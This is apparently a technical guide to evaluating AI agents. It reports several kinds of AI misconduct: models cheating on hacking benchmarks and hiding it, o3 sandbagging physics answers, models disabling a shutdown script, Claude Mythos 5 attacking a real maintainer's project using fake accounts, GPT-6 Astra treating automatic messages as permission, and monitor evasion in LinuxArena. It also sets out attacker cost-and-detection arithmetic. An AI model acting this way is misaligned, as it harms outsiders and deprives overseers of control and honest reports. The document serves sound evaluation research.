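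AISI did not count failures by cause, so the study does not report what overall share came from something other than inability. It also did not test whether fixing these problems would have raised the scores. It did establish that B4's results were not evidence about the tasks B4 had refused. The study is less informative about passes, because the initial reading covered only failures. No run was short enough for the model to have guessed the answer in its first message, but runs could still have passed by an unintended route.

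### Passes reached by a wrong or forbidden route

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct final state but breaks the rules on the way. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A GPT-5 judge then read every transcript. A run that had passed still counted as a pass only if the agent followed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

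| Agent | Tasks | Passed | Passed and met all six conditions | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks under the ordinary score but loses to it under the stricter one. The researchers read all 131 passing airline runs that the judge had rejected and agreed with about 94% of the rejections. False alarms were therefore rare, but this check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also grading its own runs, and about half of the airline tasks are faulty, as an earlier section explained.

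Only a few of these passes came from luck. Nearly half of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations on the airline tasks were false statements about policy. An agent that misquotes policy but changes the right booking can still change bookings, though it can't be trusted with the whole job. In the lucky passes, the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act, and doing nothing happened to earn a pass.

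The shares are much lower when researchers count only cheating. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search the centre's old transcripts, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. They found such cases in 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, at most 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead sent it endless random data until the server stopped responding.

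These percentages are lower bounds and are shares of all runs, including failures. If agents had passed 20% of their CVE-Bench runs, 4.8% of all runs would equal 24% of the passes.

Sediqin and colleagues tested whether agents had worked for their answers. They took the correct values, which the agent had not been given, and searched each run for where the agent got them. A value might appear in a command's output or in a file the agent had read, or the agent might simply have typed it. When the source was unclear, a model judge voted three times on whether the agent had earned the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, one of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes failed this test, compared with ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.

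The researchers manually reviewed all 49 verdicts that went against GPT-5.6 Sol, including those on runs that had not passed, and upheld every one. To see what the test missed, they planted correct values in runs it had cleared. It detected 36 of 38 values that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 that a script had printed.

### A protocol for reading transcripts

An evaluator should write the coding rules using one set of transcripts, before reading the separate set that will count. Rules written without seeing any transcripts tend to miss things. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but found that models refused in too many other ways for this to work. Each rule should name the evidence it requires, such as "the agent had seen the cookie's format before it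 forged one", and readers need a code for cases they can't decide.

The sample should include both passes and failures. Lucky passes can only be found among the passes, but a reader who sees no failures may mistake a harmless habit for the cause of success. For example, CAISI found that all 14 models it checked tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses succeeded, so guessing had not inflated the scores.

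Dubois and colleagues also suggest looking at suspiciously short passes, runs that ended near a limit, and tasks with mixed results. An evaluator who oversamples these runs has to correct for it when estimating a rate. If a reader codes all 20 short passes but only 20 of the 200 other runs, each coded run from the second group should count ten times.

Readers should not know whether a run passed, because it is easy to read a plan into a run that worked. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the result from their model judges when looking for faulty tasks in τ-bench. The result is harder to hide when the transcript reveals it. AISI's hacking runs, for example, ended as soon as the agent submitted the right answer, so the evaluator would have to remove the last few messages and have someone else label whether the agent recognised success. Dubois and colleagues add that human readers should not see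 a model judge's labels or know what the researchers expect to find.

Two people should code at least part of the sample independently and report how often they agree. The usual measure, kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

- κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa can be misleading when nearly every case gets the same code. In one of Sediqin and colleagues' samples, two readers agreed on the seriousness of 36 out of 40 false claims, or 90%. Almost all the claims were serious, so the readers would have agreed on 86% by chance, and kappa was only 0.29. Evaluators should report the raw counts as well.

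Careful readers also disagree about harder questions. Kirgis et al. and a team at Amazon separately checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench for faults, and they agreed on 41 (kappa = 0.64).

A model judge can replace one of the readers if the evaluator has measured the judge's errors against human labels. The two figures that matter are precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the judge flags. Kirgis and colleagues checked two judges against their own list of 25 faulty tasks.

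| Judge | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

Both judges produced good shortlists for people to check, but would have greatly overstated the number of faulty tasks. Judges do better on simpler questions. In Dubois and colleagues' example, the judge matched a researcher's labels almost perfectly over 400 transcripts on whether an agent had refused. After looking at the results, the researchers widened one definition and retested the judge on the same transcripts, though new transcripts would have made the test fairer.

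Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the passes that came from cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If 2% of passes came from cheating, the judge will flag 6.7% of all passes, and only about a quarter of those flags will be right. People therefore need to check the flagged runs and a sample of the unflagged ones before anyone publishes a rate of cheating.

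### How far to trust written reasoning

A fluent explanation can make a guess look like a deduction. An agent might guess a password and then write that it worked the password out from the server's settings. A reader can check the record to see whether the agent opened the settings before it entered the password, but a judge that relies on the explanation will be fooled. Sediqin and colleagues cite a 2026 study of false success claims in which confident language misled model judges. None of the judges scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

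An agent may also leave out what it did when it writes about a run. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined runs on difficult hacking tasks, using a model to look for actions outside the rules. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

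The models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. Other models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

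A transcript with no mention of cheating is weak evidence that the agent did not cheat, but an admission is stronger evidence that it did. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well. The score alone would have suggested that o3 didn't know the physics.

AISI measured whether models disclose cheating, but not how often a technical explanation, such as "this cookie is unsigned, so I can forge it", matches what led to the next command. Transcripts of long tasks may be more informative, because an agent has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. In the study of 6,390 transcripts, the scaffold did not pass hidden reasoning on to the next step, so anything the agent needed later had to appear in its messages, commands or files. Some models wrote their reasoning as comments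 in their scripts. This argument is weaker for scaffolds that preserve hidden reasoning between steps, because the evaluator may not be able to read the plan.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make reading transcripts unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. They also disagree that only results matter and that a win by an unexpected route is still a win. They reply that an evaluation is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. This is convincing when the shortcut is a leaked answer, but less so when a real attacker could use it too. For example, crashing a server by flooding it with data is a real attack, even though it doesn't demonstrate the skill CVE-Bench was testing.

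The remaining objection is that model judges bring back the problems of automatic scoring and are expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few runs closely is worth more than adding runs. The cost need not be high either, since AISI paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one statement, which would come to about £2,100 for all 6,390. But AISI got more reliable results by checking one message at a time, and this method can't show whether an action followed from something the agent had learned two hundred messages earlier. To judge how an agent reached its result, a model has to read more of the transcript at once, which makes it more likely to miss things.

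Even with a complete transcript, two careful readers may be unable to tell how an agent reached its goal. Suppose the agent opens a log file containing the secret string, then forges a working cookie and reads the same string from the server. The transcript shows both steps, but not whether the agent would have found the flaw that let it forge the cookie if it hadn't seen the log file. To find out, the evaluator has to delete the file and run the agent again.

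## Changing the goal or the situation and running again

Deleting the log file changes the situation but not the goal. If the agent can find the flaw by itself, it should still pass some runs, but if it depended on the log, it should stop passing. An evaluator can also give the agent a new goal on the same server. Behaviour aimed at a goal changes when the goal changes and persists when only the obstacles change. If the passes were lucky, there is no reason to expect either pattern.

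### Defining and measuring goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a causal definition of an agent on much the same idea. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose the practice server stopped trusting cookies and started trusting a field in the web address. An agent in this sense would switch to editing the address, but a script that always sends the same forged cookie would not, even if it had passed every earlier run. The test is fair only if the system can find out that the server has changed.

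This definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), replace it with a matter of degree: how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision, the measure is:

- goal-directedness = max over q of the average of [log q(action | situation) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

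Each q models an agent that pursues the goal with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The average is over the choices the system actually makes, and the maximum selects the q that best predicts them.

For example, an agent has to open whichever of four files the instruction names. It opens the right one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. It scores 1.15 bits out of a possible 2, and an agent that chose at random would score 0. An agent that always opens the first file would score the full 2 bits if the instruction always named that file, but 0 if the instruction named a file at random each time. The evaluator therefore has to vary the goal to learn anything from the score.

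The score also depends on which goal the evaluator has in mind. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious difficulty for anyone looking for hidden goals, but it matters less in a capability test, where the evaluator has stated the goal and only needs to know whether the agent worked towards it.

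### Abilities that models have but don't use

A low score on this measure can mean that the agent lacks skill or that it isn't using the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

- goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

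In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can using two blocks from a set of three to five. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block as a task on its own. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and its real towers average 16.2 cm. The model has achieved 1.2 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random towers, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

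Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and they often took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with shortfalls small enough to be noise. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

These models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. The method also depends on the researchers identifying the right component skills. But the result is a reason for caution about safety cases based on inability. A model that fails a long task may have every skill the task needs, and a change in training or prompting could lead it to use them.

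### Four tests

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent came to pass can make four kinds of change.

| Change | Prediction if the passes came from luck or blind search | Prediction if they came from directed work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the goal | The agent reaches the old target about as often as before | It rarely reaches the old target |
| Swap the goal | It still produces the old result, or reaches the new target only as often as chance would | It reaches the new target and leaves the old one alone |
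| Alter surface details or block the usual path | Passes disappear when a file moves or a name changes | Passes survive new names, and some survive the block if another path exists |
| Restart many times from a midpoint | The pass depended on an event that seldom recurs | Most restarts pass, or the agent usually makes the deciding discovery again |

To remove the goal, it is better to give the agent a harmless task on the same server than to give it no task, because an agent on a machine full of hacking tools may start hacking without any instruction. To swap goals, the evaluator should pick a new target of similar difficulty and test both, so that each serves as a control for the other. The third test extends Harding and Sharadin's relevant and irrelevant changes from single answers to whole runs, and it overlaps with Princeton's robustness metrics. For the fourth test, the evaluator has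 to save the state of the server as well as the agent's messages, then continue from that point with fresh random choices.

The following counts are invented. An agent makes 40 runs on the practice server under each of six conditions.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Original task | Finds the secret string in 24 of 40 |
| Goal removed: describe the site's layout | Finds the string in 2 of 40 |
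| Goal swapped: find the oldest customer order | Finds the order in 22 of 40, submits the string in 1 |
| Pages renamed, new string | Finds the string in 23 of 40 |
| Log file deleted | Finds the string in 10 of 40 |
| Log file deleted and flaw repaired | Finds the string in 0 of 40 |

The agent clearly works towards its goal. It seldom finds the string when nobody asks for it, and when asked for the order instead, it succeeds about as often as it did with the string. It also hasn't memorised the names of the pages. But deleting the log lowers its success rate from 60% to 25%, a drop of 35 points with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 55. More than half of its passes probably depended on the log. For a claim about the agent's ability to find flaws in web applications, 25% is the better estimate. The agent failed all 40 runs of the last condition, which checks for a third way in. These failures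 don't exclude one, but they make it unlikely that the agent finds one in more than about 7% of runs.

Restarts can answer the question about the single run in which the agent read the log and then forged a cookie. Suppose it opened the log at its 22nd command. The evaluator restarts it 20 times from each of three points, again with invented results:

- From the 20th command, with the log in place, it passes 12 times.
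- From just after it opened the log, it passes 19 times.
- From the 20th command, with the log deleted, it passes 5 times.

The outcome depended largely on whether the agent opened the log. Without the log, its chance of passing from that position would have been about one in four, with an interval of 9% to 49% based on 20 restarts.

A sudden rise in the success rate can come from luck or from a skilled discovery. If the rate jumps when the agent reads the login code, the evaluator should restart the agent from just before that point and count how often it reads the code again. Eighteen out of twenty restarts would suggest a method, and one out of twenty an accident. Restarts from a run that passed keep any luck the run had before that point, so estimating p still requires full runs.

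### Disputes over single striking cases

Researchers who look for dangerous motives in models often start from one remarkable transcript. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They say the ape research relied too much on anecdote, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid these mistakes, in part by using control conditions.

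A case from the ape language studies shows why controls matter. The chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. To tell which, they would have needed to know what she signed when she saw a bird away from water, or water without a bird. Similarly, a transcript in which a model deceives its operator shows only that the model can produce such behaviour. To find out what the deception was for, evaluators need to compare that run with runs where deception would gain nothing.

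Researchers used such a comparison in a 2025 dispute over shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 and some other models sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even though the prompt had told them to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to allow the shutdown. When they added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped disabling the script.

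Palisade replied with more experiments. It agreed that the wording made a large difference, but reported that several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told not to. Resistance also varied with how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

The DeepMind result is good evidence that ambiguity explained much of the original behaviour, though Palisade's reply is good evidence that it didn't explain all of it. Neither shows that a model was trying to preserve itself. A useful control would replace the shutdown with another interruption, such as a script that deletes the remaining problems. If models disabled this script as often as the shutdown script, the simplest explanation would be that they were removing an obstacle to the task. That could still be dangerous, but it would call for a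 different remedy than self-preservation would.

### A replay of the July 2026 incident

AISI used midpoint restarts to investigate an incident in its own hacking tests. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into an outsider's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

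Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked because it mistook them for part of the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by restarting the model just before it submitted the malicious code. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary that replaced the run's earlier history, then added clarifications that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 restarts at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Another model simulated the results of every command, and nothing reached the internet.

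The clarifications changed Mythos 5's stated view of the attack but did not stop the model from continuing it. In separate questioning, after about four clarifications, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it resumed the task, it still prepared or attempted an attack in every restart, even with all 16 clarifications in place. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 86% to 100%, so a mistaken belief about the maintainer can't be the main cause unless the model disregarded the corrections.

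Järviniemi and colleagues think something like that did happen. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them most. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such assistants. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that allowed a task to continue, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

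An explicit ban had a much larger effect than the facts. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 restarts. It should not have continued in any, but evaluators would normally put such a rule in the instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that the model in the replay was just carrying on with an attack already under way. The researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and counted how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

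| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
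| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column helps explain the rates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. Its score may reflect a lack of ability or opportunity more than a low propensity to attack, and might rise if an attack were easier. Claude Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended when it ran out of room for text.

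The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on what they were asked. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in that comparison often said it would and attacked anyway. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### GPT-6 Astra and an explicit rule

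AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in similar simulations and with its cyber safeguards off. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet.

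The researchers then added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." On ten scenarios, attempts fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%, with an interval of about 2% to 20%). They had chosen those ten because Astra misbehaved most often in them during early testing, so 52% isn't its general rate. The comparison is still fair because both conditions used the same scenarios. It shows that much of the behaviour depended on a gap in the rules, as in the DeepMind shutdown experiment. But the four remaining attempts occurred in runs where the rule left no gap.

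The scaffold may have contributed too. On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. Each time, it received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. In some of those runs, Astra had already identified the message as automatic in its reasoning. An evaluator could rerun the scenarios with a reply that refuses permission. If the attacks stopped, the fault would lie largely in how Astra interprets vague replies. Continuing to attack after a refusal would be a more serious problem.

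### When a model recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The measured attack rate may be too high if the model believes its surroundings are fake and attacks more freely than it would in reality, or too low if it suspects its conduct is being tested and behaves better than usual.

Astra shows the first problem. In 89% of its runs in the later experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in less than 10%. The researchers therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the replay. They still count its attacks as misconduct, since the targets were out of scope whether or not they were real. Souly and colleagues add that Astra's stated doubts may have been excuses. In one case, Astra dismissed a string as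 fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, but the string did have 64.

The newer Claude models show the second problem. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). Later Claude models raised this possibility far more often and attacked far less. AISI says it can't tell whether their behaviour really improved or they became better at recognising the test. OpenAI similarly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in an evaluation does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

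More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced runs that the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Evaluators can also compare behaviour in runs where the model's reasoning mentions a test with behaviour in runs where it doesn't. This comparison gives only weak evidence, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the runs in which it becomes suspicious may differ in other ways.

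Even a model that suspects nothing can have a goal that the test doesn't detect. An agent that wants the secret string and an agent that wants a passing score will both hack the server, and both will switch to the customer order when the instruction changes. They will behave differently only where the scorer and the instruction disagree, for instance if the scorer accepts a string that the agent knows to be wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as models become more capable, because a model with other objectives may behave well whenever that serves them. This matters less for a claim about capability, since either agent has shown that it can break in. To support a claim about what the agent will do unsupervised, the evaluator has to find situations where the two goals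 lead to different actions.

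## Where to set the pass mark for a dangerous capability

Suppose an evaluator has established that an agent breaks into the practice server by directed work in one run out of ten. Whether a 10% success rate is dangerous depends on what happens to the attacker when a run fails. If each failed run costs a few dollars and nobody notices it, the attacker can try again. If any failure brings the police, a tool that fails nine times in ten is close to useless. The pass mark therefore has to depend on the threat, and the same success rate can be far above the mark for one kind of attack and below it for another.

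### When one success is enough

One success in many attempts is enough for harm when attempts are cheap, the attacker can tell which attempt worked, and failures do the attacker little damage. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/p of them on average, so:

- cost per success = cost per attempt / p

At $10 per run and p = 10%, a success costs $100 on average. At p = 1% it costs $1,000, which is still very little for a criminal group that expects to extort a company. An unlucky attacker pays more, but at p = 10%, 29 runs costing $290 give a 95% chance of at least one success.

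The formula leaves out the cost of checking which attempt worked. That cost is almost nothing for a break-in, but if a laboratory had to spend $5,000 testing each of the agent's designs, the cost per success at p = 10% would rise from $100 to $50,100.

Detection matters more than money for many attacks. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign, for instance because the defender notices it and shuts the attacker out. Let S be the chance that the campaign succeeds before that happens. An attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the campaign survives with probability 1 − d, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance S. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives:

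- chance of succeeding before detection = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| d | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Pass@k with a large k is the right measure for the top row, because any agent that ever succeeds will get in eventually. Pass@1 is right for the bottom row, where the attacker has a single try. Most real attacks fall between these two cases.

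An evaluator can also work backwards from the tolerable risk to the pass mark. Suppose a government will tolerate at most a 10% chance that a campaign succeeds. The chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, has to stay below 5.3% if half of all failures end the campaign, and below 1.1% if only one in ten does. To rule out a p of 5.3% or more with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 56 failed runs in a row, and ruling out 1.1% or more takes about 270.

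The formula assumes that p and d stay the same from one attempt to the next, but real attackers learn from failures, and defenders repair flaws and become more alert. The formula also assumes the campaign has one target. An attacker who would accept any of a thousand companies can move on after one of them notices, so d is much smaller than for an attacker who has to get into one particular network.

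### Hacking, biology and self-replication

The value of d varies widely across hacking attacks. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a browser can do all the work on a private copy of the software, where no defender sees the failures. One success then yields an exploit that may work against many targets. For this kind of work, counting any success as a pass is close to right.

Breaking into a live network is different, and the published tests provide little evidence about d. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that, as of July 2026, its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. A pass on The Last Ones is therefore good evidence of what a model can do in a network that nobody is watching. In a defended network, d would be above zero, and p would probably be lower because defenders can stop an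 attack partway through.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the separate evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. If those tasks are a fair guide to avoiding detection, Astra is much better than Sol at attacking but no better at staying hidden, so a defender's alarms may still be quite useful.

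Low prices can make up for low skill only where detection is unlikely. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run, so DeepSeek could be 71 times less likely to succeed per run and still cost the same per success. But 71 noisy intrusions are much easier to notice than one, and if DeepSeek always stalls at the same step, more runs won't help.

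In biology, the attacker often can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes exercises in which experts and less specialised scientists tried to plan biological or chemical attacks with the model's help. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. Ten plans with only one sound one among them may help a novice little more than no plans at all, since testing each takes materials and weeks of work, and buying the materials may attract attention. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence of danger here. How often a whole plan is right is more relevant, and that rate can be far lower than the rate for each step.

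Self-replication, where an agent copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, is unusual because one detected attempt could end the campaign for every copy of the model at once. Anthropic tests a related skill with LinuxArena, which measures how often a model completes a covert side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 did so in 22% of cases with extended thinking turned off and 13.9% with it on. Suppose an agent also had a 22% chance of copying itself unnoticed on each attempt, and kept trying until it succeeded or was shut down. If every failure led to a shutdown, it would succeed 22% of the time. If only one failure in ten did, it would succeed 74% of the time. The second figure depends more on the developer's monitoring than on the model. If a model's weights are public, no single developer could shut down every copy, so the chance that a failure leads to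 a shutdown is much lower.

### The budget with the lowest cost per success

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack makes economic sense. As AISI describes it, evaluators add up the cost of all attempts, including failures, and divide by the number of successes. They repeat the calculation at several budgets, because the result depends on when each run has to stop.

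The cost per success is high when the token budget is very small, because almost no run succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the agent is stuck or has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost less than $1 on average for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

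These invented figures show how the dip arises:

| Budget per run (tokens) | Average cost per run | Pass rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.50 | 1% | $50 |
| 10 million | $2 | 10% | $20 |
| 50 million | $8 | 25% | $32 |

AISI suggests that evaluators use the dip to choose a budget that gets the most out of a model without overspending. That is reasonable for estimating an attacker's costs, but risky for measuring the limits of what a model can do. In the example, the dip is at 10 million tokens, where the model's pass rate is less than half its rate at 50 million. An attacker who fears detection would pay the extra $12 per success. With d = 0.5, the larger budget raises the chance of succeeding before detection from 18% to 40%.

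Pooling tasks is also a problem because the easier tasks supply most of the successes and so determine where the dip falls. If no run solves a task within 10 million tokens, that task's number of tokens per success is infinite at that budget, even if the average across tasks is low.

### The rules that developers use

Few developers publish a success rate that would count as dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines Critical, its top level for hacking, without specifying how often a model has to succeed. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

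In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that preliminary results for Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Because of this possibility, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated its testing environments and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Four weeks later, it concluded in the system card that Astra did meet the threshold.

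Single successes were an important part of the evidence. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 subagents and asked it to break into a browser and an operating-system kernel. Experts supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for a browser build that lacked some of the public version's protections. It adapted the exploit to the public version in another 12 hours, and it broke the kernel within 12 hours. Because this kind of work happens out of a defender's sight, one success is persuasive evidence of capability, though it gives almost no information about how often Astra would succeed.

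Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the Elite category. The two findings are compatible because the targets and set-ups differed. But which result matters more depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean, so a threshold written in words leaves much to judgement.

Anthropic also defines its thresholds in words. One of them, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's system card gives numerical marks for individual tests, but treats them as evidence to weigh rather than as triggers.

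The table compares the rules in the two companies' September 2026 system cards. On ExploitBench, models try to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

| Test | How attempts count | Mark | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | One full success in five runs earns full credit | None in numbers | Critical level: isolation, encrypted model files, monitoring of all runs |
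| OpenAI, laboratory questions | A refusal counts as a correct answer | Mostly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile | High level: safeguards against biological misuse |
| Anthropic, long virology tasks | An overall score for each task | Above 0.80 | CB-1: filters on requests, restricted access, protection of the weights |
| Anthropic, evading DNA screening | A design must meet all five criteria | All ten pathogens, by at least one method | CB-1, as above |
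| Anthropic, ExploitBench | Five runs of up to 300 turns, in each of two settings | None in numbers | Placement in one of two tiers of cyber risk |

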